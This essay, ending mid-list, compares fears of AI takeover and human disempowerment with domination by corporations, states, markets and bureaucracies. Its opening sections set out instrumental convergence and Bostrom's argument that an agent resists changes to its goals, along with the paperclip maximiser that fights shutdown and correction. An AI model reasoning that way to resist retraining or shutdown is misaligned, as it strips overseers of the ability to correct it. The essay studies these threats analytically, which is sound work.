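# Are People Already Ruled by Greater Intelligences? Comparing Domination by AI with Domination by Institutions and Markets

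## The comparison and the conclusions drawn from it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human thought. An old worry is that people will eventually build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Some novelists, political theorists and essayists reply that something similar happened long ago. People founded states and companies, and markets grew up around them. These are now richer, longer-lived and in some respects more capable than any person, but they do not reliably serve what people want. Writers who accept this comparison disagree sharply about what follows from it.

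### What people fear from AI

"Losing control" covers at least three different futures, which differ in what use the machines would have for people.

In the future of permanent subjection, people go on living and working under a power they cannot remove. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023), a political theorist's history of states, corporations and AI, describes the suspicion that we will end up working for machines that were meant to work for us. The rulers could also be human. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) warned that developers might build a supremely capable machine to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Literal enslavement is probably the least likely variant, since human workers would be of little use to a machine that does every job better than they do. But even without forced labour, people would be subjected if they could no longer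 change who or what rules them.

People might instead live as comfortable dependants without influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls the economic side of this "relative disempowerment". The economy grows and people draw an income from capital, redistribution or a universal basic income, while their share in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. The paper counts this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chooses, though some readers will not find it frightening at all. Bostrom's "false utopia" is a similar outcome, a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

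AI could also drive humans extinct, with or without attacking them. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities, though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

History provides more evidence about some of these fears than others. States and companies have plainly subjugated people, and some have kept their dependants in comfort. None has caused human extinction, although Runciman points out that they have the power to. We could not have observed such a case, because nobody would have survived it.

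### The ideas behind the fear

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at nearly everything, including scientific invention, sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on, but Bostrom expressly excluded corporations and the scientific community. He wrote that although they can do things no individual could, they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single person.

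Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people it affects want. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for both AI systems and societal systems, such as economies and governments, which makes it useful for comparing them. A largely aligned system can still be unjust, since a state could give most of its people what they want and still treat a minority abominably.

One reason to expect a very intelligent machine to be badly aligned is that intelligence does not bring human motives with it. Bostrom thought it quite possible to build a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity, and just as possible to build one with a completely arbitrary goal.

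The other part is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. It can calculate more of them with more computers, which require money and electricity, and it can't continue if someone switches it off. So even a machine with a harmless goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The same is true of a machine whose goal is to cure malaria or win at chess.

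Keeping the goal one already has is a further means of this sort, and Bostrom spelled out why:

1. An agent has a top goal, X, and could change itself into an agent that wants Y instead.
2. It judges this option, like every other, by what it wants now, which is X.
3. An agent that wants Y will probably do less for X.
4. So the agent declines to change.

By this reasoning, a machine would protect good goals as well as bad ones. One that really cared about people would want to go on caring about them, just as one with a mistaken goal would resist correction.

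Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, perhaps because well-meaning programmers made a bad mistake in designing it. It turns the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it fights any attempt to change its goal. It threatens people without malice, because it has another use for the planet they live on.

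Bostrom applied the argument to a mind with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, a condition that later retellings often drop. He said that human beings, with their competing drives, may have no top goal, so the argument may not apply to them. Nobody writes a top goal into today's leading AI models, which acquire their behaviour in training, and companies have owners, managers and departments that quarrel. The paperclip maximiser is best treated as a limiting case for both, and how closely either approaches it is a question of fact.

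### Where AI stands in late 2026

No existing system is a superintelligence, but the comparison no longer has to rely on imagined machines. The leading models work as agents that plan a task, use software, check the results and carry on for many steps without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by their "50% time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's original measurements showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements with much longer tasks and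 reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and had become harder to measure.

METR's estimate of the trend is more certain than its estimate of any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

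AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation by AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. The reasons for the second finding are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

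Cotra estimates that a doubling of overall progress means researchers are working about ten times faster. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, about four to nine times, and it must keep rising as the easier ideas run out. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

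Other evidence from the same month casts doubt on that extrapolation. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

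The AI systems of late 2026 are fast and strong on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but uneven on tasks that call for judgement. Bostrom argued that corporations are not superintelligences, partly because they do worse than individual humans in many fields. These AI systems fall short of superintelligence for the same reason.

### The claim that greater powers already rule

The reply that people already live under greater powers comes in two versions, and writers often slide from one to the other.

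One version of the comparison is about corporate agents, which are organisations, such as companies and states, that can hold aims, make decisions and act in their own name. BP can own an oilfield, sign a contract and be a party to a lawsuit, and it has outlived its founders. Runciman's examples also include the United Kingdom, China and Amazon. He describes such organisations as artificial versions of ourselves with superhuman powers. In his account, people have been building them for their own convenience since the seventeenth century and cannot be sure of controlling them.

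The other version is about undirected systems, which produce large effects that nobody decides on. Suppose a town loses its main employer because customers have found a cheaper supplier abroad. Nobody chose to put the town out of work, and no one person could reverse it by changing their mind. Markets are the standard case. Bureaucracies can be another, when each official applies the rules correctly but the outcome is still one that none of them would defend. Runciman draws the same distinction between groups that act with purpose and groups that "unthinkingly make things happen".

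Anyone who claims that corporations rule us has to show that a corporation can have aims distinct from those of its directors and shareholders. The claim that the market rules us doesn't depend on this, but its defenders have to explain how something without a will can rule anyone.

Corporations and markets also resemble different AI futures. A corporation is more like a single superintelligence with its own goal, while a market is more like the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which many AI systems displace people from the economy, culture and government without a coordinated bid for power.

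### How an argument from analogy works

To get from "institutions are like AI" to a conclusion about AI takes an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form:

1. Two things, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. S also has a feature Q.
3. So T plausibly has Q as well, or something close to it.

S is the source and T is the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned this way from the earth to the other planets. Like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they also have living creatures. The conclusion of such an argument never follows with certainty. The known similarities (the positive analogy) support it, and the known differences (the negative analogy) count against it.

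Here is one argument about AI laid out in this way, with institutions as the source:

| | Institutions | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | People made them | People make it |
| Similarity | They do things that no individual can | It does, or will do, things that no individual can |
| Similarity | Their targets, such as profit, only partly match what people want | Its goals may only partly match what people want |
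| Difference | They run on human labour and thought | It may come to need little of either |
| Difference | A new one takes time to build and staff | A new copy costs little beyond the hardware |
| Inferred feature | People have kept them partly under control | People can keep it partly under control |

Counting the rows cannot settle the comparison, because a single difference can defeat an argument if it concerns the reason the source has the feature in question. In English law, for example, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable in 1932 to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer should have foreseen such harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective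 crane, even though a crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle of ginger beer does. The workman had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects, which removed the ground for liability.

The argument in the table depends on why people have been able to control institutions at all. The fact that institutions run on human labour may be a side issue if laws, courts and elections made that control possible, but it is central if people had control because institutions cannot function without them.

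Readers who accept the same comparison can also draw opposite conclusions from it. The Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* observes that the people who make up Facebook know its users value offline friendships, but that the company has no incentive to act on this. A future superintelligence might likewise understand human values and ignore them. One reader will conclude that fear of such a machine is really fear of the modern company, and that we should worry about the company instead. Another will conclude that because this kind of indifference already exists, a superintelligence could well show it too.

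Three arguments built on the comparison have become prominent. The displacement argument, familiar from an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, is that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism, so nobody needs to take the AI danger itself seriously. The precedent argument, which draws on histories like Runciman's, is that people have lived with superhuman artificial powers for centuries and can manage AI in similar ways. The dependence argument, which Kulveit and colleagues develop, is that institutions serve people because they need people, and AI could end that need.

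## Corporations and states as artificial agents

Writers have described organisations as artificial beings for centuries, but the early descriptions leave open whether such a being has its own aims or only those of the people in it.

### Machines made of people

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes compared the state to a self-moving machine. A watch moves itself by springs and wheels, so he saw no reason to deny that it has "an artificial life". He thought people could go further and make "an artificial man", the state, which is larger and stronger than a natural one. In his comparison, sovereignty is the soul, because it moves the whole body. Officials are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each joint do its duty. Counsellors are the memory, laws are the reason and will, and civil war is death.

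This creature's makers gave it a purpose, the people's safety. Hobbes believed that people with no common power over them would live in a war of everyone against everyone, so he regarded the artificial man mainly as protection. He noticed that states have no common power over them either. Their rulers face one another like gladiators, with forts and garrisons on their frontiers and spies in neighboring countries. But the image leaves open whether a state can want something that no person in it wants. Where the sovereign is a king, the state's will may just be the king's. Runciman's history of artificial agents, which also begins in the seventeenth century, has the same problem.

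Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a more cautious comparison three centuries later. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned readers not to hand decisions to machines that learn, because such machines might not decide as people would. He extended the warning to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood". He thought that if an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, it matters little what its parts are made of. He likened such organisations to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, a charm that grants wishes in ways the wisher would never have accepted.

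Wiener's warning can apply to an organisation even if the organisation doesn't want anything. A machine that follows its instructions literally is dangerous because the person who gave it its aim may have chosen that aim badly, and the machine will carry it out anyway.

### How a group can reach a verdict that its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit make the best-known argument that some groups are agents in their own right. It starts from a puzzle about voting, which Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, illustrates with a committee of three deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure, a permanent post. The members agree that the candidate should get tenure if and only if they are both a good researcher and a good teacher.

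| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Grant tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict reasoned from the majority's premises | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. Two of the three members think the candidate is a good researcher, and two think the candidate is a good teacher, which under the committee's rule means tenure. Yet two of the three oppose tenure. If the committee votes directly on tenure, the candidate loses. If it votes on research and teaching separately and then applies its rule, the candidate wins, although most members think this is the wrong result.

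In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma and gives a more extreme version. Three workers who own their company are considering whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition has a majority of two to one. If they follow the majority view on each condition, they will give up the pay rise even though all three oppose doing so.

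Groups could try to avoid the problem by voting only on conclusions. Pettit replies that this fails over time. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. A majority might say yes to that too, even if every single member has a budget that adds up, and the party would become a laughing stock. His argument runs as follows:

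1. A group with a common purpose has to make judgements about how to pursue it, and over time it builds up a record of them.
2. Sooner or later the record will imply an answer to some new question, and most members may reject that answer.
3. A group that contradicts itself can't pursue its purpose effectively, or convince anyone that it is trying to.
4. So the group has to keep its judgements consistent as a group, even when this means overriding what most members think about a particular question.

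List and Pettit also proved that no cleverer way of counting votes will remove the difficulty. As Moen sets out their theorem, a voting rule for logically connected questions cannot meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- It always gives the group consistent and complete views.
- It counts every member equally.
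- It settles each question only by what members think about that question, and it does so in the same way for every question.

One escape is to require a large majority. With *k* propositions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects each proposition the group accepts, so at least one member, whose own views are consistent, accepts them all. But with three propositions the group needs more than two thirds, which in a committee of three means unanimity, so it will often reach no decision. List and Pettit prefer to drop the last condition and let the group's answer to one question depend on its answers to others.

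None of this requires a group mind that exists separately from the members. Pettit accepts that what the members think and the procedure they follow fully determine the group's views. He describes such groups as persons, but "of a bloodless, bounded and crudely robotic variety".

The other half of the theory concerns what an agent is. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires three things: states that represent how the world is, states that represent how the agent would like it to be, and the capacity to act on both. He argues that some organisations really have these:

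1. Social scientists cannot make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as profit-maximisers, for example, and scholars of the Cold War model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game.
2. If we have to credit something with a property in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property.
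3. So we have a provisional reason to think that these organisations really are agents.

On this view, an organisation is a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. List excludes crowds of pedestrians, and also strikes, in which people act together but remain separate agents.

The theory is not enough to support the claim that corporations rule people. The tenure committee can reach a verdict that most of its members reject, but it does so while pursuing a purpose they all share, appointing good academics. The discursive dilemma therefore shows that a group's *judgements* can differ from those of its members, but it takes a further argument to show the same about ultimate aims. Pettit also holds that when an organisation's goals conflict with a member's own, it is up to the member to decide whether to act for the organisation.

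### Whether the members stay in control

Moen objects that real committee members don't vote like the people in the table. Suppose B and C care mainly about keeping the candidate out, and know that the committee will decide tenure from its votes on the premises. B believes the candidate is a good researcher but votes no on research anyway, and C does the same on teaching. Both premises now fail by two votes to one, and the committee refuses tenure. If B and C cared more about the premises than about the outcome, they could misreport their views on tenure instead, and get their way even under a rule that started from the conclusion. The result depends on what the members want, and the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own makes no difference.

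This is a good objection to treating small committees as independent minds. It assumes that members know roughly how the others will vote, which is realistic for three colleagues but much less so for a company with thousands of staff, who see only their own part of a decision. Even when members do vote strategically, the group's official position can still differ from what they think, although particular members have then arranged the difference. After the strategic vote, the committee is on record as judging the candidate a poor researcher and a poor teacher, although most members believe neither. Moen uses the same point to argue against the idea that groups are rational believers, since members can get their group to adopt judgements that they know to be false.

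At least one study has tried to test the theory on a real institution. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines 14 US Supreme Court decisions in which a majority agreed on a reason for the ruling, but only minorities backed each of the deeper grounds for that reason. If later judges thought of the Court as a single reasoner, they should give the deeper grounds as much authority as the reason itself. They treated the majority's reason more favourably than the ground in the lead opinion in nine cases and less favourably in three, with two ties. The paper concludes that judges treat the Court as a tally of its members' views.

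I would not put much weight on this result... 

The differences were small, and the majority's reason beat both competing grounds in only seven of the 14 cases. A language model also classified the later citations. Courts are unusual in publishing how each judge voted and why, which invites lawyers to count votes. Companies usually announce one decision without saying who opposed it.

### The corporation as an intelligent agent

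In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) reaches a similar view of corporations, starting from the definition of an agent in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. The textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation has knowledge, partly in its databases and memos but mostly in the heads of its staff. It draws conclusions through business processes, in which colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's goals. It acts by buying, contracting and suing.

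A thermostat also meets the textbook definition, so meeting it proves little. The more interesting part of the argument concerns Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. (Strictly, Jobs lost his operating role and then resigned.) Kuipers argues that Apple could not have fired Jobs if the two had been the same agent, so a large corporation is distinct from even its most powerful member.

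But this only shows that Apple was not Jobs. The directors and managers could still have been the ones who wanted him out. Kuipers grants that the dismissal could be described as office politics among senior managers, but he answers that this politics is how the corporation makes up its mind, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a brain does. That is a reasonable way to describe a decision, but it doesn't tell us whether the corporation had an aim that the winning managers lacked. The test also gives different results for different companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so nobody there can remove him as Apple's board removed Jobs.

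Kuipers expects corporations of this kind to subjugate people without exterminating them, and compares our prospects to those of chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of dying out. A corporation has no fixed lifespan, so its wealth can compound for longer than any person's. Wealth buys influence over voters, especially since the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision let corporations spend money on political speech. People wrote the laws that create corporations and could in principle change them, but corporations now have a lot of influence over any changes.

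Farmers keep chickens and cows because the animals are useful, so the forecast holds only while people are useful to corporations. Kuipers imagines a financial company with no human workers or even shareholders, which would have no use for people. He doesn't think the bad outcome is inevitable, and most of his paper is about how to get corporations to behave as responsible members of society.

### "Very old, very slow AIs"

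In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk at a hacker conference in Leipzig, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) said that AI had arrived between 1553 and 1844, in the form of the "very old, very slow AIs" that we call corporations. The British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let people register a company for a fee. Like Kuipers, Stross stressed that a company can replace its people, much as a body replaces its cells. His example of a replaceable boss was Harvey Weinstein, whose film company had dismissed him that autumn.

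Stross offers an explanation of where a corporate aim could come from. Companies have different overt goals, such as making beer, building electric cars or selling life insurance, but all of them need revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or falls to a bigger rival. This is instrumental convergence, and it partly fills the gap that the tenure committee example left. Everyone at a brewery may care about beer, yet each budget meeting may still focus on revenue. The company then steadily pursues something that none of its people value for its own sake.

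Stross goes too far when he calls revenue a "paperclip-maximizer goal". He compares a company's need for money to a mammal's need for breath, but mammals don't try to breathe as much as possible. An agent that needs something as a means to an end has a reason to get enough of it, and more only if more would help. He also concedes that real companies, unlike the imaginary paperclip maximiser, pursue their overt goal as well as profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

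### Whether companies maximise profit

If companies did maximise profit, they would be much more like the paperclip maximiser than Stross's concession implies. People who think companies must maximise profit usually cite the law.

The classic case is *Dodge v. Ford*. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that his company could expand and sell cheaper cars, and the Dodge brothers, who owned shares, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. It ordered a dividend but did not block Ford's plans for expansion. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, who had taken steps to protect the company's culture at the expense of eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that because the founders had chosen a for-profit company,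 they had to promote its value for the stockholders.

The business judgment rule makes this duty much weaker. Courts presume that directors act in the company's best interests unless a challenger proves otherwise. A board that pays its staff generously or spends money on climate change can argue that this will benefit shareholders in the long run, and it will usually win. Kuipers therefore concludes that American law lets a company consider its workers, customers and the environment, provided it can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. The duty is strictest once a sale of the company is inevitable, when the board must get the highest price it can under Delaware's 1986 *Revlon* decision.

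Managers also have interests of their own. They may want a bigger company to run, a quieter life or a favourite project, and directors facing a takeover may want to keep their jobs. Kuipers notes that this last worry lies behind much of the case law on takeovers. Shareholders try to correct this by paying managers in shares, but that gives a manager who plans to leave in three years a reason to care about the share price at that point, which is not the same as the company's long-run profit.

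Competition might make corporations pursue wealth even if law and pay cannot. Kuipers claims that Darwinian evolution ensures that surviving corporations focus on accumulating wealth, but later in the same paper he suggests that evolution may eventually favour responsible corporations. If selection could produce either result, it gives us little reason to expect the first.

The essayist Gwern Branwen raises a more basic objection, that firms don't copy themselves faithfully. Natural selection requires variation, death, and offspring that resemble the parents that survived. Firms vary a great deal and many fail, but a successful firm cannot produce a thousand new firms with the same staff, habits and culture. It often can't even preserve its own culture as it grows. If firms could copy themselves faithfully, the descendants of a few superb companies would have taken over every industry by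 now.

A formula from animal breeding shows how much this matters:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is how far the survivors stand above their generation's average on some trait, *h*² is the heritable share of that difference, and *R* is how far the next generation's average moves. Suppose surviving firms score 10 points above average on single-minded pursuit of profit. If new firms inherit half of that difference, the next generation's average rises by 5 points. If they inherit a twentieth, it rises by half a point, which a change in technology or fashion could easily outweigh. The heritable share for firms is unknown, but it is presumably above zero, since managers copy their rivals and consultants sell the same advice to many firms.

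Bankruptcy can still weed out firms that keep losing money, even if firms don't pass their traits on to new ones. But every firm that covers its costs can survive, including many that could earn more. So companies have to make enough profit to survive, and many try hard to make more, but neither law nor selection makes them maximise profit. Software can pass on its traits, because a developer can copy a successful AI system exactly.

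### ExxonMobil's climate projections

The oil company ExxonMobil is a useful test case because its record shows both what people inside the company knew and what it told the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023, *Science*) compared the warming projections that company scientists reported in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the forecasts of independent academic and government researchers. They also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and made a good estimate of when human-caused warming would become detectable.

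In public, the company emphasised uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Its official position therefore conflicted with what its experts believed, much like the tenure committee's position after the strategic vote.

This can easily be explained by treating ExxonMobil as a single agent, but also by the actions of particular executives. In the first explanation, the company believed that burning oil warms the planet, it wanted to go on selling oil, and public doubt helped it to do so. These are List's three conditions for agency. In the second, executives read the research, had careers and shares that depended on oil, and approved misleading statements. The study compares projections with public claims, so it can't show who chose the public message or why.

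A change of leadership can help separate the two explanations. Rex Tillerson took over from Lee Raymond as chief executive in 2006, and the company's tone softened. In 2009 Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax, which suggests that it mattered who was in charge. Yet in 2015 he still suggested to shareholders that the climate models might be lousy. Public and political pressure had also grown, so one succession can't settle the question. The continued doubt about climate models is some evidence for an aim that comes with the job, since each new chief executive inherits the same oilfields and shareholders.

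Even so, an aim that comes with the job doesn't excuse the people who hold it. List holds members responsible for what a group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that did it, which would include executives who approved the public statements. He thinks the company should also bear responsibility when the blame we can fairly assign to individuals falls short of the harm. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a fitting extent. The disaster is a stronger case than ExxonMobil for blaming a company as well as its people, although neither the company nor anyone in it aimed to cause it.

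## Markets, bureaucracies and competition as systems nobody directs

After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, people could at least blame a company, but the residents of a town that lost its main employer to a cheaper supplier abroad have no such target. The closure still changes what they do as surely as an order would. Some move away, some retrain, and the shops that served them shut.

An undirected system governs people by changing the consequences of their options. People respond to their own circumstances, and their responses become part of everyone else's circumstances. Prices and pressure from competitors both work this way. Official rules are only partly undirected, because people wrote them and could in principle change them.

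### How prices steer people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek started from the fact that no one person has all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among many people. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half-empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge never gets into statistics, and it soon goes out of date.

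Hayek's example is tin becoming scarcer, either because someone finds a new use for it or because a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes more expensive in both cases, and he thought it very significant that the cause doesn't matter. A cannery that knows only the new price might move some of its products into glass jars. Glass then becomes slightly more expensive too, and other firms that use it start looking for something else. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for tin, their substitutes, and everything made from any of them, although perhaps only a handful of people know what started it.

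Hayek called the price system "a kind of machinery for registering change" and compared producers to engineers watching a few dials. He also wrote that when a raw material becomes scarce, tens of thousands of people "are made to use the material or its products more sparingly". That is a good description, even though no person compels them. A cannery owner who ignores the price of tin breaks no law, but the cannery will lose money and may eventually close. The owner can still choose between jars, smaller cans and lower profits, which is more freedom than an order would leave, but has nobody to ask for cheaper tin.

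Prices reflect only the wants that people can pay for. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that, at the extreme, a market starves people because feeding them is a less "efficient" use of food than helping the rich to eat more. He blames this on the combination of markets and gross inequality, not on exchange itself.

### Rules, offices and limited minds

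The German sociologist Max Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine, even though a government department, unlike a market, is full of people giving orders. In the model he set out in *Economy and Society* (1922), each office has fixed duties and a place in a hierarchy. Trained, salaried officials keep written files and decide cases under general rules, regardless of who the applicant is. The duties belong to the office, so one official can replace another without changing the result. Weber thought bureaucracy outperformed older forms of organisation much as machine production outperforms handwork. He also thought it made the official a cog who could not start or stop the machine.

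Someone at the top can still direct a bureaucracy, at least partly. Weber observed that an occupying army can keep a conquered country's bureaucracy running if it replaces the highest officials. A market has no highest official to replace, so "undirected" describes markets better than bureaucracies. The person in charge of a bureaucracy is limited mostly by a lack of knowledge. A minister is an amateur among specialists and has to rely on them to find out what the department is doing.

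The American social scientist Herbert Simon, who also helped to found AI research, explained why people need such structures. Nobody can compare every option or foresee every consequence, so people usually settle for something good enough. An organisation helps by making most of the decision in advance. A hospital's purchasing clerk has a budget, a list of approved suppliers and a standard for gloves, and buys the cheapest gloves that meet the standard without having to ask what would do the most for human health.

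The political scientist Henry Farrell builds on Simon in *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (2026). In his account, a large institution takes in more information than anyone could grasp and reduces it to a simplified representation that people use to coordinate. Markets reduce the conditions of production to prices. Bureaucracies sort people and situations into categories, and democracies rely on rough pictures of what the public wants. All of these representations lose information, but Farrell accepts that large modern societies could not work without them.

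The lost information matters because officials act on the representation. Suppose a housing rule says that nobody with a registered address counts as homeless. A woman who has fled a violent husband is still registered at the home she left. The clerk applies the rule correctly, the supervisor confirms this, and the legislators who wrote the rule never thought of her case. She might convince all of them that she has nowhere to sleep and still not get a room that night.

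Simon also thought that economists paid too much attention to markets and too little to organisations. In a 1991 passage that Shalizi quotes, he imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would report "large green areas interconnected by red lines", because almost everyone is an employee inside a green area. Most people therefore feel the effects of markets through an organisation, as when the price of steel falls and a manager cancels a steelworker's shift.

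### An alien power, or an escape from masters

Karl Marx thought that under capitalism people are ruled by something they make themselves. In *The German Ideology*, written in the 1840s, he and Friedrich Engels described how "man's own deed becomes an alien power opposed to him". In *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that producers experience their own social action as the action of objects, "which rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". For example, the price of cloth results from what all the weavers and buyers do, but a single weaver can't change it.

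Shalizi thinks Marx was fundamentally right about this. He writes that capitalism is a human product, but that each of us "confronts it as an autonomous and deeply alien force". He questions how far it makes sense to say the market has ends of its own. Marx expected people to master this power by running production together under a common plan, but Shalizi replies that a bureaucracy, or even a thoroughly democratic state, can feel just as alien to the people who live under it.

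He also argues that nobody could work out the plan. If planners treat the economy as one large optimisation problem, the best method whose speed Shalizi could guarantee takes a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

Here *n* is the number of quantities to decide, *m* is the number of constraints and *ε* is the error the planners will tolerate. If *n* and *m* both grow a thousandfold, the work grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products. A useful plan must specify where each product should be, and even a thousand locations would turn 12 million quantities into 12 billion. A computer that could solve the smaller problem in one second would need about a thousand years for the larger one.

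Computer scientists have since found methods that scale better, at least in theory, so the thousand years isn't necessarily a permanent limit. Shalizi's other objections don't depend on computing speed. Factory managers have reasons to lie to planners about what they can produce. Planners also have to decide how many towels are worth one nappy, and people disagree about such things. Shalizi advises finding the particular ways these powers hurt people and using the powers to check one another. Sometimes that means more market or democratic control, and sometimes less.

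Hayek described the market much as Marx did but judged it in the opposite way. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he agreed that people in a market economy submit to impersonal forces they neither control nor fully understand. But he thought the only alternative in a complex society was to submit to the arbitrary power of other people. When tin is scarce, somebody has to use less of it. If the price doesn't determine who, an official must, and no official could know enough to show every user that the decision was fair. The price at least doesn't depend on the buyer's religion or politics.

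This is a real advantage, but Hayek drew the contrast too sharply. Simon's Martian would see most people living under both powers at once, since they take orders from managers whose choices the market limits. (Whether a market can dominate anyone is a further question, because domination usually implies a master.) Hayek also did not regard every restriction on the market as arbitrary rule. In the same book, he accepted laws that limit working hours or ban poisonous substances, as long as they bind all producers equally. Such a law is neither a market force nor a personal command, and producers sometimes ask for one.

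### The competitive trap

In *Capital*, Marx cites an 1863 petition in which 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law on child labour. The firms said they deplored the existing conditions but could not prevent them by any agreement among manufacturers. Marx took this as evidence that competition forces kind and cruel employers alike to maintain such conditions. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the following year.

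The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the problem a name in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses the name for whatever is devouring modern civilisation. Alexander applies it to outcomes that everyone involved dislikes and nobody can stop alone. He describes how they come about:

1. Several parties compete for something, such as customers.
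2. One of them finds a way to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else that they all value.
3. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the others must copy them or drop out.
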